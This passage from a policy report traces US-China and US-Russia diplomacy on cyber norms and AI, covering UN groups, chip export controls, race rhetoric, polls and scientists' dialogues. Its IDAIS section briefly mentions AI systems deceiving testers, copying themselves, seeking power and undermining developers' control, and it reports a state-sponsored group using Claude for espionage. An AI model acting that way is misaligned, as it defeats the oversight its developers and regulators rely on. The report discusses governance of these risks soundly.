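7. protect their own critical infrastructure
8. respond to requests for help from a country under attack, and act against attacks coming from their own territory
9. keep supply chains secure and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools
10. encourage people to report software flaws responsibly and share remedies
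11. not attack another country's computer emergency teams, or use their own to attack others

*Removing the Heat from Cyber Competition and Conflict* (Healey and Maurer, 2016) traces part of this progress to a May 2015 speech in which US Secretary of State John Kerry proposed five principles. Four of them closely resemble norms in the report. The paper also suggests that governments may have agreed because the norms required them to give up little. The norms do not forbid spying. The sixth norm is the most important restraint, but it covers only damage that breaks international law, and the members had not settled how that law applied.

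### The breakdown of 2017

The next group tried to settle the question but failed in June 2017. Its members disagreed on whether a country could answer a cyber attack with countermeasures, whether it could claim the right of self-defence, and whether the laws of war applied. According to Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017), Cuba rejected the text, and Russia and China reportedly did too.

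Michele Markoff had represented the United States since the first group. Her *Explanation of Position at the Conclusion of the 2016-2017 UN Group* (Markoff, 2017) argued that clear rules would restrain victims as well as attackers, and that governments refusing to confirm the rules must believe they could do as they liked. In *Declaration by Miguel Rodríguez, Representative of Cuba, at the Final Session*, Rodríguez (2017) objected that the draft would turn cyberspace into a theatre of war, and that any state claiming to be a victim could use it to justify sanctions or even military action. He wanted a binding treaty, negotiated in a group open to every country.

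Markoff had the stronger legal argument, since a government that accepts the UN Charter can hardly reject the right of self-defence it contains. But Rodríguez had identified a practical problem, which is that a right to retaliate is most useful to countries that can work out who attacked them. UNIDIR notes that only a handful can do this well. Other governments would have to trust those countries' findings, and there are no agreed standards of proof.

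Timing may explain some of the failure. The Cipher Brief argues that the expert groups had done their best work by 2013, when the political climate was better. They had also agreed on the easier questions first.

### A permanent forum

In November 2018 a General Assembly committee approved two competing resolutions, as FCW's *U.S., Russia jockey to shape new global cyber norms* (2018) reported. The American resolution created another expert group, and the Russian one created a working group open to all UN members. Both groups produced agreed reports in 2021, although many diplomats had expected them to undermine each other. World Politics Review's *A Breakthrough for Global Cyber Governance* described the open group's report as modest in content and remarkable mainly because all 193 countries accepted it.

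A second open group met eleven times under Burhan Gafoor, a Singaporean diplomat, and finished on 11 July 2025. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, describes its two main results. One was a directory, in operation since May 2024, of diplomats and technical experts whom governments can contact after an incident. The other was the Global Mechanism, the UN's first permanent forum on the subject. The group added no new norms. Meyer, a former Canadian diplomat, writes that states have often broken the 2015 norms, for example by planting malicious software in rivals' power grids and water systems.

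Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* records that diplomats ended the new forum's March 2026 meeting without agreeing on an agenda. They agreed on one in time for the first full session, from 20 to 24 July. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026) reports that several delegations warned that AI was making attacks faster and easier. It also reports that states had objected to the attendance of several outside organisations. The forum's two specialist groups were due to hold their first meetings from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA.

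The original dispute continues. At the July session, Russian delegates again called for legally binding agreements, as the Russian association NAMIB reported in *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, warns that a UN meeting on cybercrime planned for January 2027 offers Russia another chance to promote state control of information.

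### Washington and Moscow

American and Russian officials also talked directly. In June 2013, after two years of discussion, Obama and President Vladimir Putin announced several measures to stop a misunderstood incident from becoming a crisis. The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* describes three lines of communication:

- The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical details of malicious software that seemed to come from the other's territory.
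- Officials could send formal questions about an incident through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a link that the two governments had set up in 1987 and staffed day and night.
- The White House's cyber security coordinator and a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council would have a secure voice line, built into the existing hotline system.

None of this required either country to stop hacking the other. The presidents also created a working group, which first met in Washington on 21 and 22 November 2013, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting of the U.S.-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission*. Putting the June measures into effect was a large part of the agenda, according to the copy of the statement archived by the American Presidency Project.

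Four months later Russia annexed Crimea. The United States suspended the presidential commission to which the working group belonged, and the meetings stopped. The nuclear centres stayed open, and on 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used them to warn Moscow against interfering in the American presidential election. By then Russian military intelligence had already stolen Democratic Party emails, and WikiLeaks had published many of them. The centres let the two governments ask questions and give warnings, which could help clear up a misunderstanding, but Russian leaders had acted deliberately.

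Putin later called for an agreement to prevent incidents in "the information space" and compared it to the 1972 naval agreement, according to a 2021 paper by American and Russian experts published by Russia Matters. A serious weakness of the comparison is that hackers, unlike warships, can hide, and governments can deny that hackers work for them. In 2021 Putin and President Biden agreed to expert talks on ransomware, which criminals use to lock a victim's files until the victim pays. Russian police arrested members of one ransomware gang in January 2022, but the talks ended after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine the next month.

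### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China had a narrower dispute over the theft of companies' secrets. In February 2013 Mandiant, an American security firm, published evidence that a Chinese army unit had been stealing them for years. Secretary of State John Kerry announced a US-China working group on cyber issues in April, and it first met in July. By then Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, had revealed the scale of American spying, which made it harder for the United States to complain.

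On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese officers with stealing from American companies. China denied the charges and suspended the working group, which had apparently not reduced the theft. FireEye counted 60 intrusions by Chinese groups in February 2013 (Council on Foreign Relations, *US-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*) and more than 70 in April 2014 (FCW, *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says*, 2016).

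The American government then increased the pressure. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions on people and companies involved in serious cyber attacks, and by September newspapers were reporting that he might soon use them against Chinese firms. President Xi Jinping was about to visit Washington and wanted the trip to succeed. On 25 September the two leaders announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies' commercial advantage. They also promised timely replies to each other's requests for help against malicious cyber activity, and set up regular high-level talks on cybercrime.

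The understanding left each country free to spy on the other's government and armed forces. Michael Hayden, who had run two American intelligence agencies, thought only about five countries, including his own, refrained from stealing secrets for commercial gain, so Xi had accepted a distinction that few other governments observed. Britain obtained a similar promise from him in October, and the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed the rule in November.

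### Did the understanding work?

FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) examined 72 groups that the firm believed to be based in China or working in Chinese interests. It counted 262 successful intrusions, 182 of them into American networks. By May 2016 there were fewer than five a month, according to FCW. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that intelligence officials privately agreed that theft had declined.

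These numbers are limited because FireEye could see mainly what happened to its customers, and a sceptic told The Christian Science Monitor that the sample was small. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that the hackers may simply have become better at hiding. A senior American official told Fortune (2016) that the government was not yet ready to say that China was fully complying.

The 2015 promise was also hard to verify because, like the ban on biological weapons, it depended on purpose. It covered theft for a manufacturer but not for an army, and an investigator who sees files leave a network cannot tell who will use them. FireEye, for example, found Chinese groups collecting files on navigation technology, which could help either an army or a manufacturer.

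Even if the decline was real, the understanding did not start it, since FireEye dates the decline to the middle of 2014, more than a year before Xi's visit. The firm credits a combination of Xi's reorganisation of the army, his campaign against corruption, public exposure of the hackers, and American pressure.

Exposure alone may not have been enough to deter theft. Suppose a government gains *G* from a theft, the chance of exposure is *q*, and exposure brings a penalty *P*. The theft is worthwhile unless *qP* is greater than *G*. If *G* is 10 and *q* is 20 per cent, the penalty must be more than 50 to deter it. Mandiant's report raised *q* in 2013, but the penalty was still close to zero, and the intrusions continued. The charges of May 2014 and the later threat of sanctions raised *P*.

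That fits the dates well, but so does Xi's reorganisation, which gave army units less freedom to steal for their own benefit. The understanding probably confirmed the decline more than it caused it, by giving China a dignified way to accept a rule it was already under pressure to follow.

The agreement lasted two or three years. The United States and China reaffirmed it in October 2017, during President Trump's first term. In December 2018 the United States charged two more Chinese hackers with stealing from companies in many countries, and American and British officials accused China of breaking its promise, which China denied. By then the United States and China were in a trade war, so the United States had less to offer in return for restraint and China had less reason to avoid giving offence.

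### The five questions

Russia proposed talks in 1998, before most governments had organised cyber forces, but states reached agreement only between 2010 and 2015, after well-known attacks and while the United States was setting up a military Cyber Command. This sequence is evidence against the claim that talks are easier before governments become set in treating a subject as a security issue. It does not show that talks in 1998 would have failed, since the United States declined to hold them. An early treaty would have been even harder to enforce than a later one, because investigators were then much worse at tracing attacks.

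Most of these agreements required little of governments. The norms were voluntary, and governments kept their hacking tools and their freedom to spy. China gave up the most by promising to stop a kind of theft that had benefited its companies.

No government agreed to inspections. Private security firms came closest to providing verification, because they worked inside the victims' networks and could publish their findings without revealing state secrets. However, they could not make other governments believe those findings.

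Diplomats and officials ran nearly all the talks. Markoff and her Russian counterpart, Andrey Krutskikh, both sat in the first two UN expert groups, but they defended their governments' positions and did not form the kind of expert community that Haas described. The companies that owned the networks played a small part. Microsoft proposed six norms in 2014 and suggested that the G20 meet with twenty leading technology firms, but at the UN any government could object to a company's attendance.

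The channels fared very differently in later crises:

| Channel | What interrupted it | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| UN expert groups | Disputes over international law in 2005 and 2017 | The norms of 2015, and later groups that led to a permanent forum |
| US-Russia working group | The annexation of Crimea in 2014 | The link between the nuclear centres |
| US-China working group | The American charges of May 2014 | Nothing, until new talks began in 2015 |
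| Obama-Xi understanding | The trade war and renewed accusations of theft in 2018 | A written promise that other governments could cite |

Governments ended the working groups to show displeasure. Cancelling a meeting is an easy form of protest because the public notices and neither side loses much. Closing a staffed message link is a poor one, since hardly anyone would notice and both sides might need the link the next day. This is a reason to attach new channels to old ones, as Obama and Putin did, and it is relevant to the AI incident channel that the United States announced with China in 2026. But the most durable channels also did the least to change what governments did. The only measured fall in hacking came when the United States threatened a penalty, and the first step in that campaign led to the end of the working group.

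## 2016 to 2026: How AI came to be treated as a national security matter

Armed forces were already planning for cyber operations when Russia proposed talks on them in 1998. By contrast, for a short period around 2016, the American and Chinese governments wrote about AI mainly as a source of economic growth. Chinese officials wanted AI to "cultivate new momentum for economic development" when they issued the *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* in May 2016, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. That October the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which dealt mostly with research, jobs and regulation. The report left cyber security and weapons to the last chapter, and recommended more contact with foreign governments.

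The American armed forces treated AI as a national security matter before the White House did. Since 2014, defence officials had been looking for technologies that would preserve America's military lead over China and Russia, and by 2016 they had put AI and autonomous machines at the centre of that effort.

### China's plan of 2017

The Chinese government changed how it described AI in July 2017, sixteen months after AlphaGo, a program made by Google-owned DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In the New Generation AI Development Plan, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China's cabinet called AI "a new focus of international competition" and linked it to national security. Most of the plan still concerned the economy. The cabinet wanted the core AI industry to be worth more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by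 2030. It also wanted China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

One of the plan's six main tasks was military-civilian integration. Universities, companies and the arms industry were to exchange technology for uses that included command, war-gaming and defence equipment. The plan also covered security at home, where officials hoped AI would let them notice shifts in the public mood and react early, which they thought important for social stability.

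In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), Zeng argues that the central government used security language to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public, and warns that this language could turn the industry inward and damage it. In a later book, which Forsyth calls well researched (*Book Review*), Zeng concluded that economic priorities drove Chinese AI policy more than security did. The two findings are compatible, because a provincial governor may spend more on AI if Beijing calls it vital to the nation.

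American officials had little reason to read the plan so generously. In 2020 both governments imposed restrictions that each could describe as defensive. In May President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to organisations that supported "military-civil fusion", the policy that the 2017 plan had applied to AI. Three months later China restricted exports of several AI technologies, including the kind of recommendation software that TikTok uses.

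According to *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025), the release of ChatGPT by the American company OpenAI in November 2022 made Chinese leaders more worried about losing ground to the United States and losing ideological control at home, and they responded with rules for generative AI. On 30 May 2023, President Xi Jinping chaired a party meeting on national security that called for better "security governance" of internet data and AI (Taipei Times, 2023). On the same day, scientists and technology executives published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The party meeting was mainly about threats to the Chinese state rather than to humanity as a whole.

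Xi has since combined the two themes. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the party's leading body, that China must "win superiority" in AI and master advanced chips on its own. He also warned of "unprecedented risks" and called for global rules "at an early date", according to *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), CSET's translation of the state media report.

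### The American commission

In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it, and his deputy was Robert Work, who had led the Pentagon's earlier push for AI. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." It recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips, partly by restricting sales of the machines that make them. In the same report, it also recommended talks with China and Russia on how AI might destabilise a crisis.

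In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) studied 25 American texts on AI. They distinguished threat language, which names an enemy and justifies exceptional measures, from risk language, which describes possible harms without an enemy and leads to precautions such as testing and regulation. They labelled passages by theme and compared President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI with a Commission report that they date to 2019. Regulation accounted for 20.3 per cent of the labels in Biden's order and 3.3 per cent in the Commission's report, while militarization accounted for 1.6 per cent in the order and 10.7 per cent in the report.

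They suggest that the difference may come from the type of institution or from the president in office, since threat language was more common in Trump's first term. But the mild language of Biden's order is a poor guide to when security framing began, because his administration had imposed the most severe measure yet against Chinese AI a year before he signed it.

### The chip controls, step by step

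That measure, the export controls of 7 October 2022, makes a good test of the theory that Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde proposed.

The Commission made the declaration first, followed by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. In September 2022 Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough, and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". He wanted to protect the country's technological and military lead. This is a weaker claim than the theory requires, because a country can survive losing its lead.

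Congress was the most important audience. In July 2022 it had passed a law giving the chip industry about $52 billion, by 64 votes to 33 in the Senate and 243 to 187 in the House, and companies that took the money had to accept limits on expanding in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist, described the mood to Transformer for *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." A 2018 law already let the Commerce Department impose the chip controls without a vote in Congress, but support there made a revolt against them unlikely.

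The measures followed within weeks of Sullivan's speech. Earlier controls had mostly targeted particular buyers, such as companies that supplied the Chinese army. The new ones covered the whole country and stopped Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. Singer and his co-authors note that the government designed them explicitly to protect the American advantage in AI. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the necessary machinery, introduced their own controls.

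The rule scored a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. Nvidia's A100 performed 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scored 4,992. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia slowed the connection to 400 and kept selling. Later revisions followed a similar pattern:

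| Date | American decision | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips above both thresholds, and for chipmaking machines | Nvidia sold China the A800, as powerful as the A100 but with slower connections |
| October 2023 | The connection speed no longer counted | The A800 needed a licence, and Nvidia designed the H20, which scored 2,368 |
| December 2024 | Controls on advanced memory and more machines | China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms makers use |
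| January 2025 | A worldwide licensing scheme for chips and the most powerful closed models | The Trump administration dropped it in May |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Officials relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which scores more than six times as high as the H20, for a 25 per cent share | Chip sales remained a bargaining subject around the 2026 summits |

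The last two rows fit the theory badly. Buzan and his colleagues expected a government to stop bargaining over an issue in the ordinary way once it had accepted the issue as a matter of survival. Yet by 2025 the American government was taking a share of the revenue in return for licences, while its officials still spoke of a race. Chinese regulators were questioning Nvidia about possible hidden access to the H20 and discouraging companies from buying it. Treating technology as a security matter had made it a permanent subject of dispute, but leaders were still willing to trade it.

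### New names and a race to win

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) quotes the plan's claim that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The plan called for enforcing chip controls more strictly, exporting American AI to allies, and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes a shift within a single year from managing shared risks to competing over technology.

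Two government institutes changed their names as part of this shift. Britain and the United States had announced AI safety institutes in November 2023 to test advanced models. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and not on bias or free speech. In June the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new duties included checking foreign AI systems for backdoors and malign influence, and opposing what officials considered burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

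The British change owed little to rivalry with China, since most of the dangers listed come from criminals and terrorists. The American one is more ambiguous than it looks. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced it, he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but he also gave the institute a more adversarial job. Both institutes kept testing models for cyber and biological dangers, which are among the most likely subjects for talks between rivals.

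AI's cyber abilities then made the danger more concrete. In November 2025 the American company Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to automate most of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. In 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software. People drew opposite conclusions from such models. If a few months' lead in AI lets a country find the weak points in its rival's networks first, sharing anything with that rival looks unwise. But criminals could use the same abilities against both countries, so MacCarthy and Schonander saw Mythos as a reason to start talks.

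### Does race language reduce support for cooperation?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it could make other countries feel insecure and hinder calm discussion of the technology. If a race did follow, developers would have reason to neglect safety.

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). By then many American companies and officials were describing a race with China to artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental work. He found little evidence that the Chinese government had been pursuing that goal as a route to dominance, and feared that talk of a race could become self-fulfilling. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* similarly notes that Xi speaks more of gaining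 advantages in AI than of winning or losing. But "win superiority" is close in meaning to "dominance", and China's leaders can want a stronger army without believing in artificial general intelligence.

The most direct experiment on American opinion dates from 2018, when GovAI, a research group then at Oxford, surveyed 2,000 American adults for *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of about 500. One group read a short news article urging investment to stay ahead of China, one read that an arms race could cause a catastrophic war, and one read a similar warning that appealed to common humanity. The fourth read no article. The researchers then asked everyone whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should "work hard to cooperate with China" even if that meant giving up some advantages.

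The nationalist article made little difference to either answer. The article about war reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent but had no clear effect on support for cooperation. However, all four groups first read that leading analysts believed "an AI arms race is beginning", so nobody answered without having seen race language. The results show only that stronger race language made little difference.

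Two other attempts are weaker still. In a poll by the advocacy group America's New Majority Project, the share of people who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33 per cent after they considered the threat of Chinese leadership. The pollsters asked the same people twice with no comparison group, so some may have guessed what answer was expected. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, an informal experiment on the forum LessWrong, pointed the other way. People who read about a possible military strike over AI put the chance of a US-China agreement against AI-designed biological or chemical weapons at 48 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for those who did not. But they were predicting an agreement and may not have wanted one, and 38 per cent of those who read the story authorised the strike.

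Recent surveys can show which opinions go together, but not what causes them. For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025. Asked to rate how much it would worry them if China led the world in AI, 72 per cent answered six or more out of ten. Yet when asked whom they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI, more than half of those who chose a specific kind of operator picked a multinational or a public-private partnership.

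Greater concern about China did not significantly reduce the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above". Each extra point of concern multiplied those odds by about 0.96, a decrease that could easily be due to chance, but multiplied the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" by about 1.14. By these estimates, each point raised the odds of preferring the government to a multinational partnership by roughly 20 per cent. The question did not say that China would belong to the partnership, so respondents may have imagined a partnership of allies.

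Other polls suggest that Americans care about the race less than their leaders do. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 43 per cent called American leadership in AI extremely or very important. The share was 26 per cent among those under 30 and 56 per cent among those aged 65 or over. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, an April 2026 poll, found that a majority of American voters supported stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a similar result from a poll commissioned by a campaign of artists worried about AI.

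However, people support safety rules at home more readily than they trust a rival. Li (2026) ran parallel surveys in the United States and China for *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* and found that people in both countries trusted their own government most on AI and the other country's least. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents in Brazil, Britain, Germany, India and South Africa preferred international to national regulation, while Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference.

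The evidence that race language turns the public against cooperation is therefore thin, and no experiment from 2025 or 2026 tests it well. Public opinion may also matter less than the views of officials and legislators, who decide whether to hold talks. The chip controls spread through agencies and committees without much public demand.

### The case for security framing

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) observes that armed forces already use AI to fly drones and select targets, so leaders who call AI a security matter are not inventing the danger. The paper's survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, found that most publics would accept military AI under some conditions. People who saw AI as risky were more likely to support its military use, contrary to what the researchers had expected, which suggests that fear of AI does not always lead people to demand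 restraint. Scholars in Hatz's review mostly reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition as a whole, because AI has so many civilian uses, but they accept that an arms race in military AI is possible.

A country's security measures can also protect its rival. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that makes its companies stop their models from helping with biological weapons, which makes everyone safer even though the government acts for its own safety. Better protection against Chinese theft of American models would also keep those models from terrorists. The danger comes when a government fears its rival's success more than the technology. In the extreme case Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe, a country might attack another's data centres to stop it from pulling ahead.

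The timing gives some support to the idea that security concerns prompt leaders to talk. According to Singer and his co-authors, the American and Chinese presidents first discussed AI at a summit in November 2023. That was a year after the chip controls. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, amid open competition, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to China Daily. Rivalry may not have caused the talks, since ChatGPT appeared between the controls and the first summit discussion and would have drawn leaders' attention anyway. But leaders had shown little interest in talking about AI while it seemed mainly a commercial subject.

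### When the early period ended

There was a short, incomplete period before security framing dominated. It was clearest in 2016, when the American and Chinese governments' civilian plans were mainly about growth and most important research was open. Security language became common in 2017 and 2018, with China's plan and the American commission. In 2019 and 2020, the United States restricted sales to several leading Chinese AI companies, officially over human rights abuses in Xinjiang, and both governments began controlling exports of some AI software. The October 2022 controls ended whatever remained of the period, because each government then had to assume the other would try to hold back its technology.

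The point at which China's government began treating AI as a security matter is harder to date. The government had always treated control of information as essential to its survival, so AI that could generate text or conduct surveillance became a security subject there almost as soon as it worked. American and Chinese officials could have met in 2016 with few secrets to protect, but they would have had little to discuss, because the first models that could hold a useful conversation were years away and nobody could have written a sensible test for their dangers.

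Scientists had longer than governments to work together before security rivalry set the terms. In 2017, the year of the Chinese plan, China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers on AI safety, and Singer and his colleagues found that it remained the main source. The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, nineteen months after the chip controls.

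## 2017 to 2026: Unofficial and multilateral dialogues on AI

Scientists, scholars and international bodies kept up discussion of AI between the United States and China, whether or not the two governments had agreed to talk. Much of this contact was ordinary research. Singer, Ben Bucknall and their co-authors report that American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries, including on AI safety. China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017.

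These figures are limited evidence of international dialogue. Most American papers on AI safety have no foreign author, and a paper with both Chinese and British co-authors counts once for each country. The series omits 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so it cannot show whether the chip controls of October 2022 reduced contact. People can also write a technical paper together without discussing what their governments should do.

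Companies had links too. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 a team there led by Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, a design that made it practical to train networks with many more layers. Developers around the world adopted it. Such contact spreads technical abilities as well as safety methods, which is one reason security officials came to distrust it.

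### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The longest-running unofficial talks on military AI grew out of a forum at Tsinghua University in July 2019. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua recalls in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) that people from Brookings approached a former Chinese vice foreign minister there, and the first round followed in October. Two foundations paid for the meetings, which the teams held in neutral countries, or by video during the pandemic. By June 2026 they had met 14 times, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

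The teams began by exchanging memos on how AI systems fail, and published nothing for the first few years. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, explained that a country that thinks its rival does not understand the dangers expects it to rush unsafe systems into service, and is tempted to do the same. A memo showing that the rival does understand them weakens the case for rushing.

Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote the group crisis scenarios in which an AI system caused an accident that could have been either country's fault. American and Chinese participants later played on the same teams. Schneider found the choice of scenarios revealing because each side proposed the dangers that worried it most.

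The two teams also wrote parallel glossaries so that readers can compare their definitions. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) appeared in August 2024, and the teams had added ten terms by January 2026. The work is slow, but it can expose differences like the one between American and Russian diplomats, who spent years discussing "information security" while meaning different things by it.

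Governments can ignore these talks, which David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in them, considers an advantage. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he describes the talks as a place to explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability", and says they rest on mutual interest rather than mutual trust.

American and Chinese experts met in Thailand in May 2024, a week after the official talks in Geneva (DefenseScoop, 2024). The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) records the eighth round of a dialogue that covers semiconductors. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counts twelve unofficial dialogues between China and the West, according to Kimmel, a former American diplomat.

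### Scientists propose red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) address the broader danger that people might misuse advanced AI or lose control of it. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu, convened the first meeting. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. IDAIS dates it to 31 October 2023, the day before the first AI safety summit opened nearby. The scientists at the meeting called for coordinated research and regulation to prevent "unacceptable risks to humanity".

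They became more specific in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The signatories there included Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
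- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyber attacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross another line

The scientists wanted governments to enforce these lines by registering the largest models and training runs and by making access to world markets depend on meeting global standards. They asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

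The lines mostly concern what a system can do rather than what its owner intends, so compliance should be easier to check than under the Biological Weapons Convention. A laboratory can test whether a model will copy itself to another computer. But "unduly" is hard to measure, and a model that deceives its testers might pass all the other tests.

The group turned to institutions when it met in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces its statement, which contains three requests. An international body would bring national safety authorities together and see that each country adopted minimum precautions, such as registering models and agreeing on warning signs that require a response. Once a system passed an early-warning threshold, its developer would have to submit a safety case, a reasoned argument that the system is unlikely to cause serious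 harm. New funds would pay for research on safety and on ways for one country to check another's claims without seeing its secrets.

The scientists met again in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. By then they could cite experiments in which AI systems had undermined their developers' attempts to control them. They asked governments to require safety tests before release and monitoring afterwards, and to agree on red lines that outsiders could verify. The organisers planned a fifth meeting for early 2026.

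The scientists presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials in both Beijing and Shanghai. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, from FAR.AI, a research group whose head signed the Beijing statement, reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", though they would probably have done so out of politeness whatever they thought of the proposals. IDAIS mentions no similar meeting with the American government.

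China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports dialogue but warns that the Communist Party's goals limit what Chinese scientists and companies can do, and that the Party's idea of AI safety differs from that of freer societies. Soviet scientists at Pugwash worked under similar limits, but some could still reach their leaders.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments began holding summits on AI in November 2023, when Britain invited both the United States and China to Bletchley Park.

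| Summit | Who signed the main text | Which leading AI powers did not | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union | None | Dangers of the most advanced models |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the European Union | China | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China | The United States and Britain | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI |
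| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | None | Sharing AI's benefits more widely |

The United States and China both signed the declaration at Bletchley a year after the chip controls, so rivalry did not prevent a joint statement about the dangers of AI, though the statement required very little of them. At Seoul, ministers tried to be more precise about which risks were severe, and China did not sign. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. British officials complained that the Paris declaration lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

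American policy explains only part of the move away from safety. As the summits grew, they included more countries that had little advanced AI of their own and wanted access to it. Governments showed the same preference in a 2026 UN consultation. Of the groups that sent its more than 1,500 written submissions, only governments put building up countries' AI capacity first, and most others put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

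Safety remained a subject for smaller meetings. *Strengthening global AI Safety* describes a conference Singapore hosted in 2025, where more than 100 experts from eleven countries agreed on research priorities. At the New Delhi summit, the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo named updating those priorities as a task for the coming year, according to Digital Watch's summary of the session, *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. Chinese scientists contributed to the new version, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which appeared in July and includes work on assessing the risk of losing control of an AI system.

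### Scientific reports and the United Nations

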